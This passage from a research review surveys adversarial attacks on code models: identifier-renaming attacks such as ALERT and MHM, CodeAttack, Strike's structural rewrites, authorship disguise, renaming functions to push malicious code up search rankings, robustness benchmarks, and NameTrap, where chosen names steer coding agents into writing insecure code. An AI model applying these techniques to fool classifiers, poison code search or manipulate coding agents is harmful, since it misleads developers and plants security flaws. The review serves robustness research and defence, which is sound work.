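Suppose that a classifier correctly labels `add_up` vulnerable with a confidence of 0.81 (the scores here are invented). Hiding the three occurrences of `total` one at a time lowers the confidence by 0.11, 0.15 and 0.06, so `total` has an importance of 0.32, which we assume is the highest of any variable. This ranking takes 12 queries, one for the original function and one for each of the 11 places where a variable appears. ALERT then tries new names for `total`. The confidence is 0.66 with `result`, 0.58 with `size` and 0.44 with `count`, which is low enough to change the answer to "not vulnerable". The function still has the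 bug, and `count` is unlikely to look suspicious even though it is a misleading name for a sum.

If no single pass through the variables works, the genetic search starts with one version of the program for each variable, with only that variable renamed. It produces 64 new versions per generation. On average, 70% of these come from combining two versions, and the rest come from changing one name at random. The search runs for at least ten generations, or five per variable if that is more.

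Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a relative that also learned how data moves through a program. These are the success rates:

| Target and task | MHM with ALERT's names | ALERT, greedy search only | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, defects | 35.7% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| CodeBERT, clones | 20.1% | 23.2% | 27.8% |
| CodeBERT, authorship | 19.3% | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT, defects | 55.2% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
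| GraphCodeBERT, clones | 3.4% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| GraphCodeBERT, authorship | 32.1% | 46.8% | 61.5% |

In this comparison, MHM had to use names from ALERT's list and stop after 100 rounds, so the table compares the two search methods rather than the original attacks. ALERT also needed about half as many queries as MHM, and its greedy stage alone needed 83% fewer.

The high success rates on defect detection are less impressive because both classifiers were right about only 64% of functions before the attacks. ALERT succeeded much less often on clone detection, where both classifiers were about 97% accurate. The authorship percentages all match counts out of 109 files, so ALERT's lead over MHM against CodeBERT on that task amounts to 18 files.

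### How natural the new names look

Yang and colleagues asked four programmers, each with at least four years' experience, to compare 100 short C functions with their altered versions. The changed names were highlighted, and the programmers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning". ALERT averaged 3.95, and MHM did almost as well when it used ALERT's names. The original MHM scored far lower, though the paper reports its average as 2.18 in one place and 1.86 in another.

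So the improvement comes from the list of names, not the search. However, the study had only four raters, and all the functions were short ones on which every attack had succeeded. The study also doesn't show whether a reviewer who hadn't been told about the changes would notice them.

In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) compared five attacks, including MHM and ALERT, and found that none combined a high success rate, efficiency and natural code. Code quality was highest when the new names were predicted from context and lowest when they were random. Renaming worked best inside `for` and `if` statements, so they built BeamAttack, which groups identifiers by the type of statement they appear in and tries the most promising groups first.

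### CodeAttack: replacing any token

*CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2022) can replace any token, including keywords such as `public` and operators such as `=`, as well as identifiers. It finds the most influential tokens by hiding each token in turn, then uses CodeBERT to propose 50 replacements for each of these. A replacement must belong to the same class as the original (keyword, identifier or literal value), and its number of operators may differ by at most one. The attack may change up to 40% of the tokens.

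The targets were models that translate, repair or summarize code, so success means a large enough fall in a score that compares the model's output with a reference answer. On translation from C# to Java, these were the results against CodeT5, a model that both reads and writes code:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 89.3% | 37 | 2.6 |
| BERT-Attack | 75.8% | 164 | 5.3 |
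| TextFooler | 28.3% | 95 | 2.9 |

TextFooler treats code as English, so it changed the opening keywords `public override void` to `audiences revoked canceling`, which no compiler would accept. CodeAttack's constraints prevent the most severe changes of this kind, but they don't ensure that the altered program compiles or keeps its meaning. The test snippets were fragments that couldn't be compiled, so three annotators checked the syntax by eye. They judged it correct in 70% of CodeAttack's C# examples, 60% of its Java examples and 76% of its Python examples.

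Correct syntax wouldn't be enough either. In one published example, CodeAttack changed the start of a loop from `int j = 0` to `int j > 0` and the variable in its stopping condition from `j` to `jj`. In another, it deleted a closing bracket and one of the values passed to a function. A model that faithfully translated such a program would still lose points, because its output is scored against a translation of the original program. Many of CodeAttack's successes therefore don't meet Zhang and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example.

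Jha and Reddy reply that these models treat code as text for people to read, not as a program to run. They report that annotators judged 72.1% of a mix of original and altered snippets to be original. But if half the mix was original and the annotators judged all of that half correctly, they mistook only 44% of the altered snippets for originals.

### Changing structure as well as names

*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* had combined gradients with behaviour-preserving changes as early as 2019, and later attacks added fixed rules for rewriting statements. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, instead have a language model propose changes to suit each program. Their attack, Strike, works in four stages and stops as soon as the target errs:

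1. Insert one to four harmless lines into a block of code, such as a leftover debugging check.
2. Rewrite a loop or condition in another form.
3. Reorder statements that don't depend on each other.
4. Rename identifiers greedily, using names taken from programs unlike the one under attack.

After each of the first three stages, the attack discards versions with syntax errors, favours those closest to the original and passes the most damaging one to the next stage.

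On clone detection, Strike succeeded 35.5% of the time, averaged across CodeBERT, CodeT5 and CodeGPT, compared with 17.9% for ALERT and 14.2% for BeamAttack. On defect detection, it succeeded 98.5% of the time, while ALERT's rate ranged from 50% to 76% depending on the model. Duan and colleagues then removed parts of the attack. The table shows success rates averaged over clone detection, defect detection and code summarization.

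| Target | Full attack | No structural changes | No renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 77.0% | 63.0% | 28.9% |
| CodeGPT | 65.9% | 53.2% | 29.3% |
| CodeT5 | 64.7% | 48.4% | 37.5% |

Names still do most of the work, and structural changes add 13 to 16 points.

Unlike a renaming, an inserted line or a rewritten loop can change what a program does. Duan and colleagues therefore compiled and ran the altered programs from the defect task where possible, in about 88% of cases. Between 98.4% and 98.8% of these behaved as before, meaning that vulnerable functions produced the same kind of failure and safe ones produced the same output. Counting only those programs lowered the success rate by little more than a percentage point. They had no such test for clone detection, where the evidence is limited to automatic checks of the code and ratings by 12 people.

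The defect results are limited because the classifiers were again only about 64% accurate and Strike made roughly 700 to 1,500 queries per function. It is also unclear which functions the experiment used. Duan and colleagues name a collection called Juliet, but their test set size and CodeBERT's accuracy exactly match those Yang and colleagues reported for functions from two other projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. In a further test, Strike flipped 99.96% of the correct answers of a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, but that model was only 62% accurate.

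### Disguising who wrote a program

Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, could test behaviour on a larger scale because they took their code from LeetCode, a website that automatically checks answers to programming problems. They collected 4,753 solutions by 198 programmers, and GPT-4o rewrote 4,072 of them in 28 ways, such as changing the style of names, swapping loop types or removing comments.

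Programs rewritten by a language model need to be run to check that they still behave the same way. Only 41.9% of the 114,016 programs that GPT-4o rewrote still passed LeetCode's tests. After further checks that it had made the requested change and no other, 35,498 remained, or 31% of all the rewrites.

The researchers tested eight classifiers on the remaining programs. The last column covers only solutions that Code Llama and the first six models in the table had all attributed correctly.

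| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Success against it | Success, same solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 60% | 17.8% | 13.4% |
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 66% | 15.7% | 11.0% |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | 66% | 16.6% | 11.2% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 66% | 17.9% | 11.8% |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 68% | 25.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 74% | 28.7% | 19.2% |
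| Code Llama | 7 billion | 69% | 56.6% | – |
| PbNN (older network) | – | 32% | 42.2% | – |

Dipongkor and colleagues conclude that more accurate language models tend to be easier to fool. MHM's results fit this, since the more accurate of its two targets was also the more vulnerable. Jin and colleagues concluded the opposite for text. There are also exceptions among the code models. PbNN was by far the least accurate and among the easiest to fool, and CodeBERT was less accurate than the two ContraBERT models but was fooled more often. Code Llama is hard to compare with the others because the researchers could train only 0.24% of its parameters.

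The two most accurate of the fully trained models were also the largest, so size may matter more than accuracy. When Dipongkor and colleagues measured which tokens influenced each answer, they found that the smaller models used many kinds of token, while the larger ones depended on a few, such as identifiers for UniXcoder. A change that removes the information in one kind of token therefore does more damage to the larger models.

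Removing comments, removing unused code, and adding print statements were among the most effective changes. But comments are evidence of who wrote the code, so some of the resulting errors reflect lost information more than a flaw in the model.

GPT-4o received no feedback from the classifiers, which severely limited it. When it only renamed variables, it succeeded 18% to 25% of the time against five of the models, while ALERT succeeded 67% to 80% of the time. ALERT also had the advantage of taking its replacement names from the same pretrained model that the target was built on. Dipongkor and colleagues consider this unrealistic for an attack on a commercial service. This dependence also prevented them from running ALERT on DeepSeek-Coder or Code Llama, which aren't masked language models.

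### Pushing the wrong code up the search results

A code search engine typically uses a model to turn each function and the user's request into lists of numbers, then ranks functions by how close their lists are to the request's. An attacker who publishes code in a public repository may want an irrelevant or malicious function to rank first. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, raise such a function's rank by renaming its identifiers to suit a particular request.

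They choose names with a small model whose parameters they can read, CodeT5+, and then use the result against other models. Replacing a token t of an identifier with t′ gets the score

(e_t′ − e_t) · Σ gᵢ + 0.1 × max (e_q · e_t′)

Here e is a token's embedding, and gᵢ is the gradient of the similarity between the function and the request at the i-th place where t occurs in that identifier. The first part is HotFlip's estimate, summed over those places because they must all change together. The second part rewards tokens that resemble some word q in the request. The new name must also keep the original's style, such as its underscores or capital letters.

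For the request "fastest way to load data", the attack took a file-writing function called `write_fits`, renamed it `load_fast`, and renamed its variables. The function's similarity to the request rose from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+, and from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, which is about 60 times larger and was not used to choose the names.

The next table shows the effect on search, measured by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right function always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. In the first test, each request had its own set of candidates, and the attack altered 10% of the irrelevant ones to match the request. In the second, 20 requests shared a collection of 500 functions, with one altered function aimed at each request.

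| Search model | Separate candidates | Shared collection |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 74.1 → 1.8 | 79.0 → 40.8 |
| OASIS | 80.6 → 6.0 | 78.9 → 67.0 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 83.0 → 6.0 | 81.2 → 66.8 |
| Voyage-code-3 (commercial) | 87.1 → 9.5 | – |

The first test is close to a worst case because many functions compete with the right one for the same request. In the second, more realistic test, the right function usually stayed in the top five. But it often lost first place, and that may be all an attacker needs.

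This attack transfers much better than TextFooler's synonym swaps, largely because it puts words from the request into the code. The average gain in similarity on Nomic-embed-code fell from 0.39 to 0.23 without the reward for resembling the request, but only to 0.35 without the gradients. The attack is therefore a refined form of stuffing a web page with popular search terms, and it works because many models rely on matching words. Wang and colleagues also adapted CodeAttack to this task. For 1,000 pairs of requests and functions, CodeAttack made 10.8 million queries to Voyage-code-3 and raised similarity by 0.05, while their own attack made 1,000 queries and raised it by 0.28.

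Large language models were vulnerable too. When GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro had to pick the function that matched a detailed description, altering two wrong candidates cut accuracy on C++ from 92% to 70% for GPT and 72% for Gemini. On Python, accuracy fell from 96% to 81% for GPT and from 95% to 79% for Gemini. The attack needed plausible names to work well. Without the rule about style, accuracy on C++ fell only to 87% for GPT and 90% for Gemini.

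These altered functions behave as before, so they are still wrong answers. But a person skimming the results could also be misled by a function named `load_fast` that writes a file, and would have to read its body to notice. Renaming a function can also break the rest of the program, because code that calls it by its old name will fail unless the attacker changes that code too.

Retraining gives less protection than it first seems to, as with text. Yang and colleagues' retrained CodeBERT was right on 87.6% of the ALERT examples that had fooled the original model, but they didn't run a new attack on the retrained model. Wang and colleagues ran one after training CodeT5+ on a mixture of ordinary and altered code. The old altered functions then gained only 0.04 in similarity, down from 0.40, but functions altered to fool the retrained model gained 0.35. Training only for robustness reduced the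 new attack's gain to 0.07, but the right function then appeared in the top five for only 43% of requests, down from 88%.

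## Misleading models that write and explain code

An attacker can alter two inputs to a model that writes code: the task description, which says in ordinary language what the program should do, and existing code, such as a half-finished function that the model has to complete. The attacks on classifiers succeeded when a label changed, but a program has no label, so researchers run it on a set of tests. The model fails if its program gives a wrong output on any of them.

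Consistent renaming doesn't change how existing code behaves, so the original tests still apply. Editing a description, however, can change what the program should do. If "at least four characters" becomes "at most four characters", a program that follows the new description will fail the original tests, and the researchers will count a correct response as an error.

### Measuring robustness with tests

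*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark built from more than 30 kinds of small changes to descriptions, function names, program structure and layout. In one example, the code-writing model CodeGen correctly completed a function called `remove_lowercase` but failed when it was renamed `removeLowercase`. In another, a paraphrased description led the model InCoder to write `!=` instead of `==`, so its function gave the opposite answer every time.

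The benchmark compares results before and after the changes:

- **Pass** is the share of original tasks that the model solves.
- **Robust Pass** is the share of tasks that it solves in every one of several altered versions.
- **Robust Drop** is the relative loss, (Pass − Robust Pass) / Pass.
- **Robust Relative** is the share of tasks on which the result changes in either direction.

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and each task has five altered versions. The model fails at least one altered version of 18 of the 60 solved tasks. It also solves at least one version of six of the 40 failed tasks, and all five versions of three of those six. Robust Pass is then (42 + 3)/100 = 45%, Robust Drop is (60 − 45)/60 = 25%, and Robust Relative is (18 + 6)/100 = 24%.

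ReCode changes prompts at random and doesn't use the model's answers to find more harmful changes, so a determined attacker could do more damage. Human annotators judged that more than 90% of the altered prompts kept their meaning. Synonym swaps can distort technical terms, though. One changed "in a string" to "in a chain", but a string in programming is a piece of text.

### OpenAttack on task descriptions

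Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, combined 28 of ReCode's changes with six attacks from the OpenAttack library. They tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: two versions of CodeGen, InCoder, GPT-J, CodeLlama and Llama 3. The tasks came from two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (974).

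The researchers sorted their changes to the function descriptions by size. In the description of a function that tracks the largest number so far in a list, a character-level change turned "rolling" into "rollibg". A word-level change added synonyms, so that "given moment" became "given moment here and now". A sentence-level change translated the description into German and back. They altered all the descriptions before testing the models, so they couldn't use a model's failures to improve the attacks.

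Liu and colleagues conclude that word-level changes do the most damage and sentence-level changes the least. Their results for descriptions mostly support this. Word-level changes caused the largest median Robust Drop in nine of the 12 combinations of model and problem set, and tied for the largest in another.

But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a change's size from the effect of the tool that made it. OpenAttack supplied three of the six word-level methods, one of the five character-level methods and none of the sentence-level ones. The table shows results for each of the two tools on Llama 3, the strongest model in the study. Each cell gives the range of Robust Drop across methods, and a negative figure means the model did better on the altered tasks.

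| Change to the description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| ReCode, characters | 0% to 16.8% | 1.0% to 4.8% |
| ReCode, words | 9.5% to 16.8% | 0.7% to 7.9% |
| ReCode, sentences and line breaks | −3.7% to 14.7% | −0.2% to 5.0% |
| OpenAttack, all six attacks | 0% to 3.2% | 40.3% to 45.9% |

On MBPP, the choice of tool mattered far more than the size of the change, but the same six attacks had almost no effect on HumanEval. It is also odd that attacks ranging from typos to synonym swaps all lower Llama 3's performance on MBPP by between 40% and 46%. These drops may share a cause that has little to do with wording, such as how the researchers put the altered descriptions back into the tasks. For three models, the HumanEval results for HotFlip are identical to those for a variable renaming, which suggests a clerical error.

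The researchers read a sample of about 380 altered tasks to check whether the changes preserved meaning. ReCode's changes generally did. OpenAttack's were more aggressive and sometimes made the description less coherent, but the paper doesn't report how often either tool's changes preserved meaning. The largest losses on MBPP therefore come from the changes most likely to be invalid, and some answers counted as failures may be reasonable responses to a garbled request.

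### Changes to the code itself

When Liu and colleagues altered code instead, the evidence that word-level changes do the most harm was much weaker. These changes, mostly new names for functions and variables, caused the largest median drop in only five of the 12 combinations.

The paper gives most weight to Robust Pass, which makes statement-level changes seem less harmful than they were. On HumanEval, Llama 3 solved a median of 65.2% of tasks after statement-level changes and 61.6% after character-level and word-level changes. However, five of the six statement-level changes applied to tasks that came with half the solution already written, compared with half of the character-level and word-level changes. Those tasks were easier to begin with. Measured by Robust Drop, statement-level changes did as much harm as character-level changes (0.9%), and word-level changes did more (1.8%).

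One statement-level change, inserting code that never affects the result (such as a loop that runs zero times), reduced the number of problems Llama 3 solved by 22% on HumanEval and 29% on MBPP. For the Python-only version of CodeGen, the reduction on MBPP was 90%.

Layout also affected performance. Replacing spaces with tabs unexpectedly raised CodeLlama's score on HumanEval from 18.9% to 56.1%. Liu and colleagues rank CodeLlama as the least robust model, but this increase suggests that something about the original formatting lowered its score. Its percentage drops are also sensitive to small changes, because without the half-written solutions it solved only nine of the 164 problems, so each one it lost was an 11% drop.

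Even adding a comment, which has no effect on how a program runs, could make a model fail more often. The researchers inserted the line "This is a randomly inserted comment" into each function. On HumanEval, the multilingual version of CodeGen then solved 59% fewer problems, while Llama 3 solved as many as before.

All these models are far behind current ones. Llama 3 solved 58% of the unaltered HumanEval problems when given only a description and a function name, while the best models exceed 95%, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). A high score on short problems doesn't show how well a model handles harder ones. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) estimated the smallest change to a description that makes a model write incorrect code, and found models less robust on complex tasks and on advanced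 topics such as data structures and multi-threading (where a program does several things at once).

### People and models read disguised code

Programmers sometimes obfuscate code to stop others from copying it or working out how it operates. Obfuscation makes a program harder to read without changing its behaviour. Two studies from the University of Texas at Dallas used it to compare people with language models.

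In the first, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, gave 50 computer science undergraduates 12 questions each. Every question showed a short function and an input, and asked for the exact output. The students had 75 minutes, with pencil and paper but no other help. There were 20 functions, half in Python and half in JavaScript, and each had five versions:

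- **Original:** The code is unchanged, except that a neutral placeholder replaces the function's name.
- **Uninformative names:** The variables have short, meaningless names.
- **Misleading names:** The function and its variables have names that make sense but belong to unrelated programs.
- **Altered control flow:** The steps still run in the same order, but extra machinery hides that order from the reader.
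- **Combined:** The code has both uninformative names and altered control flow.

In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) then gave the same questions to seven small models, using 21 prompts. The table shows how often the students and three of the models were right.

| Version | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
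| Original | 40.5% | 63.8% | 45.0% | 15.6% |
| Uninformative names | 38.7% | 64.2% | 44.0% | 23.4% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% | 12.4% |
| Altered control flow | 34.1% | 57.0% | 37.6% | 16.8% |
| Combined | 31.1% | 56.2% | 33.0% | 19.8% |

The students averaged 140 seconds on the original code and took about a minute longer on disguised code. Their accuracy fell by at most nine percentage points. With only about 120 answers per version, even the largest drop could be due to chance, and the two-point effect of renaming certainly could be. Some functions were too laborious in every version. One required adding up a long series to reach 927, and only one of the 12 students who saw it with its original or misleading names got it right.

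Misleading names reduced the two most accurate models' accuracy more than altered control flow did, whereas students appeared to do worse with altered control flow. The models' result came almost entirely from JavaScript, so it rests largely on ten functions. Compared with uninformative names, misleading ones cut the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 58% to 38% in JavaScript but only from 70% to 65% in Python. SmolLM3's accuracy fell from 45% to 26% in JavaScript and hardly at all in Python.

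Le and colleagues also tested whether models and people found the same questions hard. The correlation with the students' accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 for the four models trained to reason step by step before answering, and was close to zero for the other three. The model with the highest correlation, Phi-4 Mini, was right at most 6% of the time, so a model didn't have to be good at the task to find the same questions hard as people did. The true correlations may be higher, because about six student answers per version of a function give only a rough measure of difficulty.

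The most experienced students scored highest on the versions with misleading names, at 55.6% compared with 40.5% on the originals. No model showed this pattern. Le and colleagues take the students' result as a sign that experts reason about structure and ignore names, but these students were undergraduates, and the group gave only a few dozen answers per version.

### Misleading names and confidence

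Besides causing an error, a misleading name could make the model more confident in its wrong answer. Le and colleagues tested this on 50 further problems with nine models, measuring confidence as the average probability a model gave to the words of its own response.

Replacing uninformative names with misleading ones had no general effect on the models' confidence in wrong answers, which rose on 24 problems and fell on 26. This confidence tended to fall in the models specialized for code and to rise in the two distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but it fell in SmolLM3, which also reasons step by step.

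The researchers did find more confident errors in one subset of responses, where the new names were especially far in meaning from the originals and the model's uncertainty was concentrated on those names. In that subset, 10% of responses were both wrong and unusually confident, and accuracy was 21%, compared with 5% and 32% for responses that met neither condition. The subset has only 80 responses, so the 10% is eight responses, and the researchers had looked at several other ways of dividing the data.

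### NameTrap: names that lead agents to write insecure code

A coding agent is a language model connected to software, called a scaffold, that lets it read files, edit them and run programs. The scaffold also affects robustness. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) compares agents on whole projects and on rewritten versions that behave the same. A model that was robust with one scaffold or project could be the most brittle with another.

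Agents often read code that strangers have published. In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the names in such code can lead an agent to write insecure code. The agent had to fill in missing parts of a Python file. Only the names in the file had been changed, and it contained no instructions to the agent and no security flaws. An attack succeeded if either of two automatic scanners found a particular type of flaw in the code the agent added.

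The table shows how often this happened in the completions that the scanners could analyze. "Chosen names" are those selected to produce the flaw.

| Agent | Chosen names | Random names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 56.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| OpenCode | 30.8% | 17.7% | 13.1% |
| mini-swe-agent | 26.7% | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| Claude Code | 25.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Codex | 24.7% | 7.1% | 3.9% |
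| OpenHands | 23.4% | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| Average | 31.1% | 11.8% | 6.6% |

The chosen names led to flaws more often than random ones with every agent, so unfamiliar code alone doesn't explain the effect. The size of the effect is less certain. The unaltered files score zero by design, because Chang and colleagues kept only files that produced no flaw in ten attempts. A file that leads to a flaw 5% of the time would pass that screening 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so a few of the flaws might have appeared without any renaming. The files with chosen names also had to produce the flaw once in a trial before they counted, which favours them in the comparison. There were also few files, and Aider's 56% appears to come from ten files with ten attempts each.

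The main limitation is that all six agents ran on the same model, a version of Qwen-3.5-27B compressed to use less memory. The table therefore compares the scaffolds around one fairly small open model. It doesn't show how Claude Code or Codex performs with the stronger models their makers supply.

A second experiment ran ten models in three of the agents. In OpenCode, attacks succeeded 5% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 75% against Gemma-4-31B, the lowest and highest rates in the experiment. The rate for Gemma fell to 11.8% in Codex, which agrees with the earlier finding that robustness depends on the combination of model and agent. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged from 8.8% in Codex to 40% in OpenCode, though the OpenCode figure covers only one type of flaw. None of the ten was among the most capable models of late 2026, so the rate for those remains unknown.

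Reminding the agent to avoid security flaws lowered the average success rate across the 30 combinations only from 22.3% to 19.2%, and the rate rose in 15 of them. Seven analysis tools also found none of the targeted flaws in the altered files, because the flaws appear only in what the agent writes. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend scanning every change an agent makes before accepting it. But scanners can raise false alarms, and a warning doesn't prove that anyone could exploit the code, so the success rates may be somewhat too high.

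No human programmers took part, so it is unclear whether the same names would lead a person to make the same mistakes.

### People as writers of adversarial code

In these experiments, software changed the code, and people read it, answered questions about it or judged whether a change had kept its meaning. The study closest to a human attack is by Mastropaolo and colleagues, who tested GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant. According to *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025), they reworded task descriptions partly by hand and partly with automatic methods. They wanted to see how much the resulting code changes when equivalent instructions are worded differently, rather than to revise a description until the model fails.

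A coding version of Adversarial NLI would ask programmers to do that second job while interacting with a live model. Tests would immediately show whether the model's program was wrong, whereas Adversarial NLI needed two or three other people to confirm each error. Someone would still have to check that the tests match the description, and the study of OpenAttack's rewordings shows how much can go wrong when that check isn't thorough.
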